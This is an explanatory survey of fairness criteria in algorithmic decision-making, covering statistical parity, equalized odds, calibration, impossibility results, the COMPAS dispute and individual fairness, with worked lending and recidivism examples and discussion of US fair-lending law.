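# Normative ideals of fairness in algorithmic fairness research: how they are specified and whose values they cover

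## What a fairness ideal is and how it becomes a test

Algorithmic fairness is the study of when computer predictions, and the decisions based on them, are fair to the people they concern. Banks use statistical models to predict who will repay a loan, employers use them to predict who will do well in a job, and courts use them to predict who will be arrested again. Developers build many of these models with machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in records of past cases and applies them to new ones. The field also covers translation tools and search engines, but systems that help allocate benefits and burdens have attracted the most work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*.

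A fairness ideal is a general statement of what a fair decision system or a fair society would be like. A critic needs some idea of this to call a system unfair. Two examples of fairness ideals are "group membership should make no difference to who gets a loan" and "people who are alike in the ways that matter for the task should get similar decisions". Researchers can't check such statements directly against a bank's records, so they translate them into something they can calculate.

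Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, describe how most technical work proceeds. Researchers outline an ideal and use it to specify a formal standard, usually some kind of parity between groups. They treat the distance from parity as the degree of unfairness, then modify the system to perform as well as it can while staying at or near parity. Sahlgren, in *When the Ideal Does Not Compute*, distinguishes a fairness criterion, which is the formal condition a system must satisfy, such as equal approval rates, from a fairness metric, which is a number that measures how far the system departs from that condition. One criterion can have several metrics.

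### The notation and the confusion matrix

Four symbols recur in the literature. X is the set of features the model uses, such as income and credit history. A is the group a person belongs to, Y is the outcome the model is meant to predict, and Ŷ ("Y-hat") is the prediction or the decision based on it. For a lender, Y = 1 means the applicant repays and Ŷ = 1 means the lender approves the loan. Many models first produce a score, often written R, and the lender approves every applicant who scores above a cutoff.

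How to define the outcome Y is a choice. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, uses credit data published by the US Federal Reserve as its worked example. In that example, "bad performance" means being 90 days late on at least one account, or having a new collection account or public record item, within a set period. A different definition would classify some of the same people differently.

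Comparing Y with Ŷ gives four possible results, which statisticians lay out in a confusion matrix:

| | Applicant would repay (Y = 1) | Applicant would not repay (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Lender approves (Ŷ = 1)** | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| **Lender refuses (Ŷ = 0)** | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

Suppose that a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, a and b. In group a, 800 people would repay. The lender approves 640 of them, and also approves 60 of the 200 who would not repay. In group b, 600 people would repay; the lender approves 420 of them and 70 of the other 400. (A real lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The example pretends that it does.) These invented counts yield the rates on which most fairness criteria draw:

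| Rate | How to calculate it | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / all applicants | 80% | 60% |
| Approval rate | (TP + FP) / all applicants | 70% | 49% |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 70% |
| False negative rate | FN / (TP + FN) | 20% | 30% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 30% | 17.5% |
| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 91% | 86% |

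The base rate is the share of a group that actually has the predicted property, here repayment. The true positive rate is the number of people who got a loan and repay it, divided by the number who would repay. The positive predictive value has the same numerator, but its denominator is the number of people who got a loan.

"Positive" refers to whatever outcome the model predicts. If the same lender predicted default instead of repayment, a false positive would be a reliable applicant whom the model marks as a bad risk, the opposite of its meaning in the table. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn that this reversal often causes confusion. The names of the criteria also vary. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, call the field's terminology and notation "wildly inconsistent". For example, "predictive parity" usually means equal positive predictive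 values, but Sahlgren gives the formula for equal true positive rates under that name.

### One ideal, followed through for a lender

One ideal is that group membership should make no difference. Deleting the group variable A from the data rarely achieves this, because in a large data set the remaining features tend to contain the same information, and training on them tends to produce much the same model. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of a browsing history. Visits to one particular website may be only slightly more common among women than among men, but a model that combines many such weak signals can predict a person's gender quite accurately.

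The lender therefore needs a criterion based on results or causes, and the ideal does not specify which. Fazelpour and Lipton point out that "no difference" can be read statistically, meaning that decisions must be independent of group, or causally, meaning that group must have no effect (or a negligible average effect) on decisions. Testing the statistical version requires only data about decisions and groups. Testing the causal version also requires a trustworthy model of how group membership influences income, credit history and other factors, which the lender may be unable to build. A weaker form of the ideal permits a difference between groups if the legitimate aim of the decision, which for a lender is repayment, accounts for it. The same lender can pass under one version and fail under another, so choosing between them is a further value judgement.

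Suppose the lender reads the ideal as statistical parity, which requires it to approve each group at the same rate. It then needs a metric, which could be the difference between the two approval rates (21 percentage points) or their ratio (0.70). It must also decide how large a departure from parity to tolerate. Some researchers set the minimum ratio at 0.8, following the "80 percent rule" from discussions of US discrimination law, and the lender fails by that standard.

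The last step is to intervene, and there are three places to do it:

- Before training (pre-processing), the lender can transform or rebalance the data so that the features no longer carry information about group.
- During training (in-processing), it can make the learning algorithm search for the most accurate model among those that keep the gap small. This can preserve the most accuracy, but the lender needs access to the raw data and the training code.
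- After training (post-processing), it can leave the model alone and adjust the decisions, for example by setting a different cutoff for each group. This works even on a model bought from someone else.

Suppose the lender takes the third course and lowers the cutoff for group b until it approves 700 people there too, and that 120 of the 210 extra borrowers repay. The gap in approval rates is now zero. But group b's true positive rate has risen from 70% to 90%, above group a's 80%, and its false positive rate has risen from 17.5% to 40%, above group a's 30%. The share of approved borrowers in group b who repay has fallen from 86% to 77%. A lender that had adopted the weaker ideal, under which repayment may justify a difference, would still see unequal treatment, with true positive rates that now favour group b. The lender also has to use group membership in deciding every application, although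 it wanted to make membership irrelevant, which is a common objection to post-processing.

The criteria also conflict on real credit data. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan compare several lending rules on Federal Reserve data for 174,047 people, assuming that a bad loan costs six times what a good one earns. Maximising profit with a separate cutoff for each group gave Asian borrowers twice the true positive rate of Black borrowers. Equalising approval rates gave Black borrowers more than three times the false positive rate of Asian borrowers. In an earlier analysis of the data, Hardt, Price and Srebro found that a single cutoff for everyone earned more than equal error rates did, and that equal approval rates earned least. The size of the lost profit means little, because the cost ratio is made up and the researchers could only move cutoffs, not retrain the score. But the choice of criterion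 changes who gets credit regardless of those details.

### Where the ideals come from

US anti-discrimination law is one main source of fairness ideals. The term "protected group" follows the Civil Rights Act, and researchers nearly always compare groups defined by the traits that such statutes list, such as race, ethnic origin, sex, and religion. Lending falls under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which also covers marital status and age.

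Two legal doctrines have clearly shaped the ideals. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their group. Disparate impact concerns rules that do not mention group but whose effects fall more heavily on one. Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, link the first to the fairness of a procedure and the second to the fairness of its outcome. Fazelpour and Lipton find that researchers cite cases such as *Griggs v. Duke Power*, in which the Supreme Court ruled against job requirements that excluded Black applicants and had no shown connection with the work. They find that researchers also cite *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, in which an appeals court asked almost the same question that underlies the causal ideals of fairness, namely whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race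 and all else had been equal.

Statistical parity, however, covers only part of the legal test for disparate impact. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) explains that disparate-impact liability applies to lending practices that have discriminatory effects and lack a legitimate business justification. Statistical parity captures the discriminatory effects but doesn't account for whether the lender has such a justification.

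The law can also change. In April 2026 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a final rule ending its use of disparate impact to enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reported. The bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) presents the change, effective July 21, as a clarification of what the statute requires. The Federal Trade Commission also dropped disparate-impact enforcement, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026). Lenders still face disparate-impact liability under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*. On October 29 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the bureau's rule. The change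 weakens the case of a researcher whose only argument for equal approval rates was that US credit law discourages unequal ones, but it doesn't affect the case of one who thinks unequal rates are wrong in themselves.

The second source is intuition. Some authors start from judgements about fair allocation that they expect most people to share, and a few collect such judgements from the public. The third source is political philosophy, which Fazelpour and Lipton find is cited less often than the other two. Their example is the paper by Dwork and colleagues that introduced individual fairness, the requirement that similar people receive similar decisions. That paper cites the philosopher John Rawls in support.

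In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers in educational testing developed criteria closely resembling today's. The most influential was Anne Cleary's, under which a test is unbiased if knowing a student's group does not help predict later results once the score is known.

### The COMPAS dispute

The choice of ideal became a public question through an argument over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. It does not use race as an input. In May 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years, counting any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants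 as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, rejected the conclusion. Its reply, which survives in summary as equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, objected that ProPublica had used statistics that ignore the difference in base rates. In the data, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants had a new recorded offence within two years. Northpointe preferred to measure how often a higher-risk rating proved right, which was 63% of the time for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. The company also alleged technical errors in the analysis, but ProPublica's percentages and Northpointe's come from the same table and are compatible. ProPublica divided by the number of people who did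 or did not reoffend, while Northpointe divided by the number the tool had flagged.

Computer scientists soon proved that when base rates differ, no imperfect tool can equalise both kinds of rate except in unusual circumstances, so more statistics could not settle the dispute. Neither could the maxim that like cases deserve like treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the maxim supports both sides, because "like" can mean people who go on to behave alike or people with the same score. The entry also says the literature has "a hole at its very center", because authors argue over measures without saying what they take fairness to require.

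### Ideal and nonideal theory

Philosophers call reasoning from a picture of perfect fairness "ideal theory". Rawls divided the theory of justice into ideal and nonideal parts. Ideal theory works out the principles of a just society on the assumptions that nearly everyone complies with them ("strict compliance") and that circumstances are favourable. Nonideal theory drops those assumptions and covers how societies should respond when many people break the rules, past injustice has left its effects, or resources fall short. Rawls put ideal theory first because it supplies both the goal and the standard for measuring actual societies. For a lender, strict compliance would mean that schools, employers and other banks had all treated its applicants justly before they applied. Fazelpour and Lipton describe the sequence from ideal to intervention as ideal theory on a small scale, since it too measures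 an actual system by its distance from a perfect one.

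## Ideals of parity between groups

Most fairness criteria compare how a decision system treats groups. They are based on three ideals: each group should receive positive decisions at the same rate, the system should make mistakes about each group at the same rate, and a given score should mean the same thing in every group. An auditor can test all three with only a record of groups, scores or decisions, and outcomes, which helps when the model is a trade secret.

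Suppose a lender receives applications from 100 city residents, of whom 50 would repay, and 100 rural residents, of whom 20 would. In both groups its model approves 80% of the applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would not. (The numbers are invented.)

| | City | Rural |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Approved, would repay | 40 | 16 |
| Approved, would not repay | 10 | 16 |
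| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Approval rate | 50% | 32% |
| Approved applicants who repay | 80% | 50% |

The error rates are equal, but the model approves city residents more often, and its approvals are much less reliable for rural ones.

### Equal rates of positive decisions

Statistical parity, which some authors call demographic parity, requires that for any two groups a and b

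P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the left side is the probability of a positive decision for a member of group a. The lender does not meet this criterion, because its rate of positive decisions is 50% for one group and 32% for the other.

The best argument for statistical parity is that it doesn't use Y. Suppose lenders used to charge rural borrowers more interest, which caused more of them to default. A model trained on those records will rate rural applicants as bad risks, and it may well pass any test that treats the records as the truth. Comparing approval rates doesn't rely on those records. Statistical parity also suits decisions that distribute opportunities. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers it a good fit for hiring and university admissions, where an institution may want or be obliged to take people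 from different groups in equal proportion. She considers it hard to justify for predicting crime.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, repeat two objections to statistical parity that Dwork and colleagues had made. First, a lender can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. This can happen without ill will whenever the lender has little data on one group. Second, statistical parity rules out even a perfect predictor. A lender with perfect foresight would approve 50 city residents and 20 rural ones. To approve 50 in each group, it would have to make 30 rural loans that it knew would fail. Hardt and colleagues think that a perfect predictor can hardly be discriminatory. Someone who thinks past injustice explains why fewer rural residents can repay could disagree.

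Comparisons of selection rates also have less legal authority than computer scientists often think. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* points out that the minimum ratio of 0.8 between groups' selection rates is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination. As a screening test, it often flags practices that need no further scrutiny and misses some that do.

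### Equal error rates

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds instead:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

For y = 1, this condition requires equal true positive rates across groups, and for y = 0, equal false positive rates. The full condition is also called separation or error rate balance. Equal opportunity is a weaker version that keeps only the requirement for y = 1. A lender satisfies it if people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group, even if the chances differ between groups for people who would default.

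Both rest on the idea that people who behave the same way should fare equally well. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) write in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that innocent members of one group who get higher risk scores than innocent members of another "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". A perfect predictor always meets the criterion, which therefore doesn't penalise accuracy as such.

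Unequal error rates also lead to unequal penalties. Suppose a court jails every defendant with a higher-risk rating for a year and releases the rest. Chouldechova showed that, among defendants who would not reoffend, the difference in average jail time between two groups equals the sentence length multiplied by the difference in their false positive rates. With the COMPAS rates of 45% and 23%, Black defendants who would not reoffend would spend about eleven weeks longer in jail on average than white ones. More serious charges and longer records do not fully explain the difference in false positive rates. In an earlier version of the paper, Chouldechova (2016) still found a considerable difference among defendants charged with misdemeanours who had few earlier offences.

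Hardt and colleagues also argue that the criterion gives lenders an incentive to improve their predictions. Suppose a model finds 80% of the city applicants who would repay but only 60% of the rural ones, with the same false positive rate for both. A lender that adjusts only the finished decisions has no new information about rural applicants, so it can't raise their 60% without also approving more people who will default. To equalise the rates, it has to make worse decisions about city applicants, partly at random, and it loses money until it finds data that predict rural repayment better. The criterion therefore shifts the burden of poor prediction from the badly predicted group to the lender, and partly to city applicants who would have repaid but now get no loan.

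### Scores that mean the same for every group

The third ideal applies most naturally to scores. Sufficiency requires that for every score r

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = b)

Calibration within groups is stricter than sufficiency because both sides must also equal r. Among applicants with a score of 0.7, it requires that 70% of city residents and 70% of rural residents repay. If 50% repaid in both groups, the scores would satisfy sufficiency but not calibration. Many authors, including Chouldechova, use "calibration" for the weaker condition. For yes-or-no decisions, the counterpart is predictive parity, which requires equal positive predictive values. The lender fails this test because its values are 80% for one group and 50% for the other.

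*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that a decision-maker who sets one threshold for everyone needs calibrated scores. Kleinberg and colleagues explain that calibration removes a clear reason to treat people with the same score differently because of their group. A loan officer would have that reason if they noticed that a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance of repayment for city residents but 50% for rural ones.

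A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity once the lender applies a cutoff. If approved city applicants score far above the cutoff while approved rural applicants cluster just above it, the city applicants will repay more often even though every score is accurate.

### Why the criteria conflict

The lender in the example can't make its approvals equally reliable and keep both error rates equal. An identity from Chouldechova's paper explains why. Let p be a group's base rate, TPR and FPR its true and false positive rates, and PPV its positive predictive value. Among approved applicants, the ratio of defaulters to repayers is (1 − PPV)/PPV. The same ratio follows from the error rates, because approved defaulters make up FPR × (1 − p) of the whole group and approved repayers make up TPR × p. Equating the two and rearranging gives

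FPR = [p/(1 − p)] · [(1 − PPV)/PPV] · TPR

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 for city residents and 0.25 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.2 for rural residents. Because the base rates differ, the error rates can be equal only if the positive predictive values differ.

Suppose the lender also requires a PPV of 80% for rural residents. If it keeps their false positive rate at 20%, their true positive rate would have to be 320%, which is impossible. If it keeps their true positive rate at 80%, their false positive rate must fall to 5%, which means 4 bad rural loans instead of 16. A better model might achieve this, and would then satisfy both predictive parity and equal opportunity. An imperfect lender with equal PPVs can therefore equalise one error rate, but not both.

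Applying the same formula to each group's base rate, PPV and true positive rate in the COMPAS data gives false positive rates of about 44% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. These rates match ProPublica's counts apart from rounding.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. They considered any rule that sorts people by their features and gives each a score between 0 and 1 as an estimate of the probability that the person is positive, meaning that they have the predicted property. They set three conditions:

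- Calibration within groups: in each group, a fraction r of the people with score r are positive.
- Balance for the negative class: people who are in fact negative have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who are in fact positive have the same average score in both groups.

A rule can meet all three conditions only if the features allow perfect prediction or the two groups have equal base rates. Let x be the average score of negatives and y the average score of positives. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups, so a group with base rate p has an average score of x + p(y − x). The gap between the two groups' average scores is therefore (y − x) times the gap between their base rates. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so the two gaps must be equal. If the base rates differ, y − x must be 1. Since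 scores run from 0 to 1, every positive person then has a score of 1 and every negative person a score of 0, which is perfect prediction.

The proof holds for any method of computing the scores, so it covers human judges as well as software. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a rule can almost meet the three conditions only if its predictions are almost perfect or the groups' base rates are almost equal.

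Replacing calibration with a weaker condition doesn't necessarily remove the conflict with equalized odds. The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed base rate tracking, which requires only that the gap between groups' average scores match the gap between their base rates. Calibration implies this condition, and the proof that calibration conflicts with equalized odds used no other consequence of it. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, accordingly showed that base rate tracking also conflicts with equalized odds outside trivial cases.

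Stewart (2024), in *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness*, illustrates the conflict with just six people:

| Group | Scores for risk of reoffending | Who reoffends |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Persons 1, 2 and 3: 2/3 each | Persons 1 and 3 |
| White | Persons 4, 5 and 6: 1/3 each | Person 6 |

The scores are perfectly calibrated, since two-thirds of the people with a score of 2/3 reoffend and one-third of those with a score of 1/3 do. But person 2 has a complaint that calibration doesn't answer, which is that their score is twice that of persons 4 and 5, although none of the three reoffends. Among those who do reoffend, the Black members' average score is again 2/3 and the white member's is 1/3.

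The table also shows a weakness of calibration, which rules out scores that are wrong on average but permits scores that amount to a racial profile. Each person's score in the table is the base rate of their race, and the assessor has made no attempt to distinguish between members of the same group.

Giving all six people a score of 1/2 would satisfy both balance conditions but break calibration. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) quantifies this trade-off for scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole. It adds the miscalibration between groups to the imbalance in scores, giving more weight to scores and outcomes that are common and that both groups share. For yes-or-no outcomes, this total equals the model's mean squared error (the average squared distance between score and outcome) multiplied by a measure of how unevenly the groups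 divide between outcomes. That measure is a group's share of the positives minus its share of the negatives.

In Stewart's table the mean squared error is 2/9. Black people are two-thirds of those who reoffend and one-third of those who do not, a difference of 1/3. Total unfairness is the product of these two numbers, 2/27 or about 0.074, and all of it is imbalance. If everyone scores 1/2, the mean squared error rises to 1/4 and the total to 1/12, or about 0.083, all of it miscalibration. Elzayn and Goldin found the same pattern when they applied standard fairness software to the COMPAS data. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and they tended to raise the total because they made the model less accurate.

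This identity weakens the common view that fairness requires sacrificing accuracy, since a more accurate model always has less total unfairness to distribute. But the total is a net figure, so unfairness to one group can cancel unfairness to the other, and Elzayn and Goldin state that it doesn't determine which distribution is right.

Elzayn and Goldin also found that the impossibility need not hold when the outcome has more than two values. Suppose a lender predicts what fraction of a loan each person will repay, and all fractions are equally common. The lender can tell only whether someone will repay more than half, so it predicts 0.75 for those people and 0.25 for the rest. Suppose also that one group makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower half, but that within each half, repayment doesn't depend on group. The predictions are then calibrated for both groups, and people who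 repay the same fraction always get the same prediction, even though the groups differ in average repayment and the predictions are crude. Real data will rarely be this neat, and Elzayn and Goldin also give conditions under which the impossibility returns.

### What the choice assumes about the data

The arithmetic does not determine which criterion to give up. One approach is to ask what could justify treating people unequally. *Fair equality of chances* proposes the principle that people who are equal in whatever justifies inequality should have the same expected benefit, whatever their group. This principle becomes equalized odds if the actual outcome justifies inequality and the decision is the benefit, and sufficiency if the decision justifies inequality and the outcome is the benefit. Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, start from people's welfare instead.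 They found that statistical criteria have no general connection with welfare, but that under certain conditions equal error rates coincide with an absence of envy between individuals.

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, trace the disagreement to an assumption about data. They distinguish the qualities on which an institution would like to base a decision from the measurements it actually has. A college may care about grit, for example, but all it can see is a score on a questionnaire about grit. Because nobody observes the underlying quality directly, a designer has to assume something about it. Friedler and colleagues describe two assumptions:

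- "What you see is what you get": the measurements reflect people's real qualifications, apart from small errors.
- "We're all equal": the groups have nearly the same distribution of real qualifications, so any large difference in the measurements comes from the measuring.

Each assumption supports a different mechanism. If the measurements are sound, a college can be fair by treating applicants with similar measurements similarly. If the groups are really equal, it can avoid discrimination by giving them similar decisions overall, as statistical parity requires, even when the data are badly distorted. But equalising decisions between groups that really differ disadvantages members of the better-qualified group, and relying on distorted measurements passes the distortion on to the applicants.

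Equalized odds and calibration don't fit neatly under either heading, but both treat the recorded outcome as true, so errors in the record can distort them. Hellman (2020) points out in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that data on reoffending are really data on arrests. If the police are more likely to arrest Black reoffenders than white ones, the recorded base rates are wrong. ProPublica and Northpointe both relied on such records, so this error would affect both sides' figures.

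Friedler and colleagues are right that a table of scores and outcomes can't settle the matter alone. Hardt and colleagues similarly proved that situations with different causal structures, and perhaps different demands of fairness, can produce identical statistics. But other evidence can help. Friedler and colleagues cite research showing that verbal questions on the SAT, a US college admissions test, function differently for African-American students, which is a reason to doubt "what you see is what you get" for that test. They also allow a second reading of "we're all equal", in which the groups do differ but the college should ignore the difference because applicants can't control its causes, such as poor local schools. On that reading, the assumption is a moral judgement that better measurement couldn't refute.

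### Whether any of the criteria is necessary for fairness

Another response to the impossibility results is to deny that fairness requires all the criteria. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, lists eleven criteria and argues that at most one of them, calibration within groups, is necessary. He describes an algorithm that is plainly fair, in the sense that it is not unfair to individuals because of their group membership, and checks which criteria it violates.

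In his example, each person receives a coin at random, and each coin has a label that gives its true probability of landing heads. The people then go at random into room A or room B. The algorithm reads each label, uses it as the person's score, and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land in exactly the expected proportions, the results are:

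| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (coins that land heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Predictions of heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Average score, coins that land heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score, coins that land tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The algorithm violates statistical parity, equalized odds, predictive parity and both balance conditions, even though the base rates are equal. It satisfies only calibration within groups. Yet it does not take the room into account, it uses exactly the right information, and no other method would predict better. Hedden concludes that the criteria it violates can't be necessary for fairness.

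A difference in error rates between groups may show only that one group has more people near the cutoff, where any method makes more mistakes even if it holds everyone to the same standard. In a talk abstract published in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Sharad Goel warns that forcing these rates to be equal can harm the groups it is meant to protect. For instance, a lender that lowers its cutoff for one group makes more loans to people in that group who are likely to default. Goel also thinks calibration gives little assurance that decisions are equitable.

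Hedden acknowledges that real cases differ from his. Rooms have no history of oppression and don't influence how coins land, whereas race influences both people's circumstances and the features that a model uses. He replies that one clear counterexample is enough to show that a condition isn't necessary. The logic is sound, but it leaves open whether equal error rates are necessary for fairness between races. *People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, summarised in Hertweck 2023) argues that morally distinct types of prediction call for different fairness constraints. One difference is that a coin's label describes that coin alone, while a lender scores an applicant by looking at what happened to other people who resemble them.

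Hellman defends a role for error rates on different grounds. She argues that whether a score is equally accurate for each group bears on what a judge should believe about a defendant, but fairness usually concerns what the judge should do, and errors matter more to that. She focuses on the ratio of false positive to false negative rates. If a tool errs mostly towards detention for one group and mostly towards release for another, its data may be biased, or it may be compounding an earlier injustice. She treats the imbalance as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfair in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King similarly see unequal ratios as initial evidence that whoever uses the tool doesn't care equally about the groups.

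Hedden can accept much of this. He grants that a violation of the other criteria may be evidence of unfairness, and he separates the fairness of a prediction from that of the decision based on it. He also suggests that the best remedy is sometimes to keep the algorithm and set different thresholds for different groups. Reich and Vijaykumar, whom Elzayn and Goldin cite, showed that designers can satisfy both calibration and equal error rates by applying the first to scores and the second to the decisions based on them. Someone could therefore hold Hedden's view of scores and ProPublica's view of sentencing, but would then give up predictive parity for the decisions.

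A stronger defence maintains that equal error rates are necessary. Stewart notes that Grant has defended a version of equalized odds against Hedden. One way to defend it is to change what counts as an error. Suppose that being "positive" means having a coin biased towards heads, whether or not it then lands heads. The algorithm now classifies everyone correctly, so both rooms have error rates of zero and the counterexample disappears. The motivation is that people who are equally qualified at the time of a decision should face the same risk of a mistaken refusal. Disadvantage tends to produce misleading evidence, such as a patchy employment record, about people who are in fact good risks, so these mistakes are likely to fall unevenly. However, the new criterion is much harder to check, because court records show who was arrested again but not who was truly high-risk on the day of the hearing.

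Calibration has critics too. Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that nobody thinks a lack of calibration amounts to unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hu objects that everyone belongs to many groups, and that only a perfect predictor gives scores that mean the same thing in all of them.

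In a footnote, Hedden himself raises a difficult case in which the coins have no labels, but the algorithm's designer knows that every coin in room A has a 0.1 chance of landing heads and every coin in room B a 0.3 chance. The scores can then be calibrated only if they depend entirely on the room, just as the scores in Stewart's table depend entirely on race. Hedden says that if calibration and blindness to group can't both be necessary for fairness, he would be inclined to give up blindness.

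## Ideals of like treatment and of decisions that do not depend on group

Parity criteria constrain only totals and averages, so a lender can satisfy any of them and still approve one applicant while refusing another who is almost identical. Two other kinds of ideal protect individuals. Individual fairness requires similar decisions for people who are alike in the ways that matter for the task. The causal ideals require that a person's group not be a cause of the decision.

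### Treating similar people similarly

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave individual fairness its formal version. For every pair of people x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

- M is the decision rule. It gives each person a probability for each possible outcome, such as a 70% chance of admission to a college.
- M(x) and M(y) are the probabilities that x and y receive.
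- D is the distance between those two sets of probabilities. For a yes-or-no decision, one standard choice of D is simply the difference between the two chances of a yes.
- d(x, y) is a number, here from 0 to 1, for how dissimilar the two people are with respect to the task.

If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of admission can differ by at most ten percentage points. An ordinary cutoff breaks this condition because it admits everyone who scores 1400 and nobody who scores 1390, though these applicants hardly differ. To favor higher scores and still comply, the college has to raise the chance of admission gradually with the score. A college that gives everyone the same chance also complies, whatever the measure of distance, because the condition never requires a difference. Dwork and colleagues therefore ask the institution to state how much it loses from each possible decision.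 A computer can then find the rule with the smallest expected loss among those that meet the condition.

The choice of d can change whether the same decisions count as fair. Suppose that Rosa, who went to a poorly funded school, scored 1500 on the SAT, and Tim, who went to a wealthy one, scored 1600. A college gives Rosa a 60% chance of admission and Tim an 80% chance, so D is 0.2.

| Similarity measure | d(Rosa, Tim) | Verdict |
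|---|---|---|
| Difference in raw scores, divided by 400 | 100/400 = 0.25 | Fair, because 0.2 is less than 0.25 |
| The same, after adding 100 points to Rosa's score | 0 | Unfair, because 0.2 is more than 0 |

Both measures are plausible. The raw measure suits a college that considers the score a good guide to who is ready for its courses. The adjusted measure suits a college that thinks a student from Rosa's school needs more talent or effort to reach 1500. The measures also differ for Rosa and a classmate of Tim's who scored 1500. The raw measure requires the two students to have the same chance, while the adjusted measure allows Rosa's to be up to 25 points higher.

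The inequality is the same in every case, so the moral content is in the similarity measure d. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge this and call justifying access to such a measure one of the most challenging parts of their framework, though they note that some admissions offices add points for disadvantaged students. They want the measure to be public and open to revision, and they expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it. Ideally it captures who is truly similar, but it may instead be the best approximation that society agrees on. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, doubt that such agreement is possible. They describe similarity between people as an "essentially contested construct", meaning that people who understand it differently would still disagree even with perfect measurements.

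Even with a good measure of similarity, treating similar people similarly does not guarantee fairness. A college that rejects every applicant would meet this standard. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) cites the philosopher Will Fleisher for the point that consistency may be necessary for fairness but is not sufficient.

### Asking people who is similar

Much of the later research tries to obtain the measure by asking people. Few people can rate how similar two defendants are on a scale from 0 to 1, so researchers mostly ask for comparisons. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) proposes building the measure from the judgements of a qualified and fair-minded "human fairness arbiter".

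In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019) do without a measure. They think that people often can't explain their idea of fairness but can recognise particular cases of unfairness. In their framework, people look at pairs of individuals and decide whether the two should get the same treatment, whether one should do at least as well as the other, or neither. A learning algorithm then looks for the most accurate model that is consistent with those judgements. The framework covers only relative treatment, a limit they illustrate with a remark attributed to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser after the Columbia University protests of the 1960s. He reportedly said that the police had treated him unjustly, because they hit him without provocation, but not unfairly, because they hit everyone else too.

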